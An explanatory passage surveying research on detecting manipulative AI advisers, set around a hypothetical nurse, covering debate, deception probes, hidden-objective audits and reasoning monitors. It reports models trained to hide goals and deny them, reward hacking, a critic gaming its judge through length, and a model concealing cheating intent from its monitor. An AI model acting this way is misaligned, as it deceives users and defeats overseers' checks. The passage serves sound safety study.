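Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent after consulting a single AI that argued for one answer, and 88 per cent after a debate. In related tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

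These results fit the theory well, but the conditions were favourable. The debaters' advantage over the judges was access to the text, not greater intelligence. The debaters could quote from the text, and software marked genuine quotations as verified, so the judges had some evidence that no debater could fake.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

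The rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant, but partly because the judges started below 50 per cent, so switching to guessing would also have improved their accuracy, to about 50 per cent. The final figure matches 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when the researchers had groups of judges vote and gave more weight to confident votes.

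Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Replacing human judges with cheap AI ones could therefore remove the benefit of debate.

### When debate favours the wrong side

Debate helps only if arguing for the truth gives a debater an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with an AI, truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident initially. The advantage of arguing for the truth was also smaller for AI than for human persuaders, perhaps because the AI was more persuasive in general. If so, the advantage could shrink further as AI improves. An opponent might restore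 some of it, but Nora is undecided, like the people for whom the paper found no advantage.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side of a debate uses rhetoric designed to exploit common errors of judgement, such as being impressed by jargon. In the study, 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The evidence was the same with and without the rhetoric. In some debates the side accusing the real culprit used it, and in others the side accusing an innocent suspect did.

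The rhetoric moved verdicts toward the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had kept only debates in which it swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. 30 per cent of people could say which side had used it. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others, so noticing the rhetoric seems to have helped people resist it. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest, though better judges may have been more likely to look at such evidence.

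Even the order of speaking affected accuracy, with judges right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side went first and 41 per cent when it went second. Showing each debate to different people in both orders would balance this out, but that doesn't help Nora, who makes her decision only once.

Having one AI argue both sides might take fewer resources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people who questioned GPT-4 on subjects where it was right 75 per cent of the time. Seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no advantage overall. The method might still be worth using for someone who fears manipulation, because she most wants to avoid accepting a wrong answer on trust.

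Developers can also use debate while training a model, so that it has less to gain from misleading its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without the critic and 74.7 per cent with it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

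In early trials, however, the critic learned to win nearly every debate by writing more and more, because the judge favoured long criticisms. After some trial and error, the researchers solved this with a word limit, but they could see the problem only because mathematics problems have known answers, which a debate about Nora's career does not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also points out that debate, like the other methods in the earlier games between unequal AI systems, worked less well as the gap in ability widened.

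### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words. As a language model processes a piece of text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these numbers while the model makes statements that they know to be honest or false. They then give each number a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum tends to be high for falsehoods and low for honest statements. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probability that the statement is a lie is

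p = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·h + b)).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent and a sum of 3 gives 95 per cent. This is a linear probe, the simplest kind, and it takes very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect deception by a Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive replies. But Cooney and colleagues cite a later test in which probes of this type did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in their own study probes failed to detect models lying about hidden goals.

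In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more data and more complex probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer that contradicted a document it had just read, then say "Yes" when asked whether it had answered accurately. Some of the new probes combined activations from many layers and words instead of using a single layer and word.

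The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the one the user had requested. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probe ranked a step toward the secret task above an innocent step 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best AI reader that saw only the agent's actions. The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent. At that limit, a probe on one large model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the secret steps than a leading AI reader.

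### Catching a false denial

Probes are most useful when a reader can't tell from the text whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers who asked about computer chips toward renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. Nora's adviser does almost exactly the same thing. A reader would learn nothing from the denial, since an honest model would say the same thing. The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials and flagged 2 per cent of the honest ones. If one adviser in a hundred had such a goal, about one flag in three would be correct, a far higher share than for any of the AI readers in the table.

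For five of the eight models with hidden goals, probes ranked false denials above honest ones more than 90 per cent of the time. The figure was about 82 per cent for two others and 63 per cent for the last. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring how likely it was to say no is much simpler, and did about as well on average. This also needs access that ordinary users lack, because a model's reply doesn't show how likely it was to give a different one.

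The Bird Labs model steered only business customers and behaved normally with people on the free service. When free users asked about the hidden goal, the model gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of these cases. The researchers suggest that, in this setting, the model might in some sense believe it has no such goal. A probe measures what the model represents as false at that moment, so finding no deception in one setting doesn't guarantee honesty in another.

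A bigger limitation for Nora is that these probes detect only statements the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't aim to catch statements that are misleading but true. If the adviser tells her ten true facts in favour of the clinics, even a perfect lie detector would flag none of them.

She could partly work around this problem by asking whether the adviser knows anything that might change her mind. A fact checker could hardly expose a false "no", but a probe might catch it. Follow-up questions worked well for agents' actions, though the researchers didn't try them on selective advice. For the probe to work, the adviser would also have to represent its omission as something that mattered to her, and an adviser that had simply learned which facts get nurses to sign might not do that.

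### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Nora might want to know what the adviser is trying to achieve, not just whether it is lying. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, including things that users wouldn't want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which like Nora could only talk to the model, did not.

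There were too few teams to tell which kind of access mattered most. The training data contained documents about the scoring system's faults, so searching the data was a powerful method by itself. A goal that emerged without such documents might not leave evidence that is as easy to find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*, using an AI investigator instead of human teams. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question each model at length and then make ten guesses. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. This rose to 58 per cent with its most effective extra tool, which had another AI write many varied texts for the model to continue.

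Tools that examined the models' internal workings helped less, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some of these tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise or didn't draw the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might do better. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models that researchers had taught the behaviour through written descriptions, but in far fewer on models they had taught through examples. A system's own goals wouldn't come from a written description of them, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

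Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An investigator that lists referral fees, flattery and eight other possibilities has found the adviser's goal only if somebody can tell which guess is right. But even a short list would be a useful start for an interface like DISARM, which can display an AI's aim only if somebody knows it.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. A company or another AI can check this text for signs of manipulation. If Nora's adviser wrote that she seemed anxious about disappointing people and that mentioning ambition might get her to sign, a reader could detect the manipulation without a probe. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often wrote that they were willing to manipulate users.

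This evidence is useful only if the model does its relevant thinking in writing and training hasn't discouraged it from writing down what it is doing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a case where the second condition failed. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Another model could often catch this by reading the first model's reasoning. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that showed intent to cheat, the first model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

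Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it had greatly improved. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. The cheating did not involve manipulating people, but if a company penalised its adviser for writing about how to influence nurses, the adviser might similarly stop writing about it but continue to influence them.

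The researchers could detect the hidden cheating because they had another way to tell when the model cheated. Manipulation is harder to measure independently, so people might not notice if a model learned to hide it. Baker and colleagues applied their penalty on purpose, but Hollinsworth and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on a model's reasoning. They add that models are becoming more capable without writing out their reasoning. They left the reasoning out of many of their tests because future monitors may not be able to rely on it.

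Nora often couldn't read the model's reasoning anyway. Srivastav and colleagues could study the reasoning of one openly available judge model, but not that of o3 or Claude Opus 4, which don't return it. Where reasoning is available, an incriminating passage is strong evidence of manipulation, but reasoning that looks innocent only weakly suggests honesty.

### What is left for people to detect?

People can't smell carbon monoxide, but they can trust an alarm that has been tested with real gas. A tool for detecting manipulation could be tested in a similar way. An auditor could plant 100 manipulative conversations among ordinary ones and count how many the tool finds. If it finds all 100, its true miss rate is probably below 3 per cent, because a tool that missed 3 per cent would find all 100 only about one time in twenty.

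That figure holds only for manipulation like the planted kind, and manipulation can take other forms. Researchers planted all the hidden goals in these studies, so they could check the answers. Even then, they couldn't always be sure what they had created. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model on which their probe did worst didn't believe it had the hidden goal it was denying.

Using several tools helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose a probe and an AI reader each miss 30 per cent of manipulative conversations. If their misses are independent, only 9 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same subtle cases, 30 per cent still do. Using both tools can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest conversations, together they could flag as many as 20 per cent, and someone has to decide how to handle them.

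That person may not judge impartially. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. They concluded that those people probably did better partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Nora will keep some of that advantage longer than most people, since she knows what she told the adviser and what matters to her, but this knowledge won't help her interpret a probe.

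She also can't run most of these tools herself. She can paste her conversation into another chatbot or ask it to argue for the hospital, but she needs the company that runs the adviser to provide a probe, a full audit or the adviser's reasoning. That company earns a fee whenever a nurse signs with the clinics. An outside inspector with the same access could run these checks for her, but she would then have to judge the inspector's independence and record, which at least means judging people rather than an AI.
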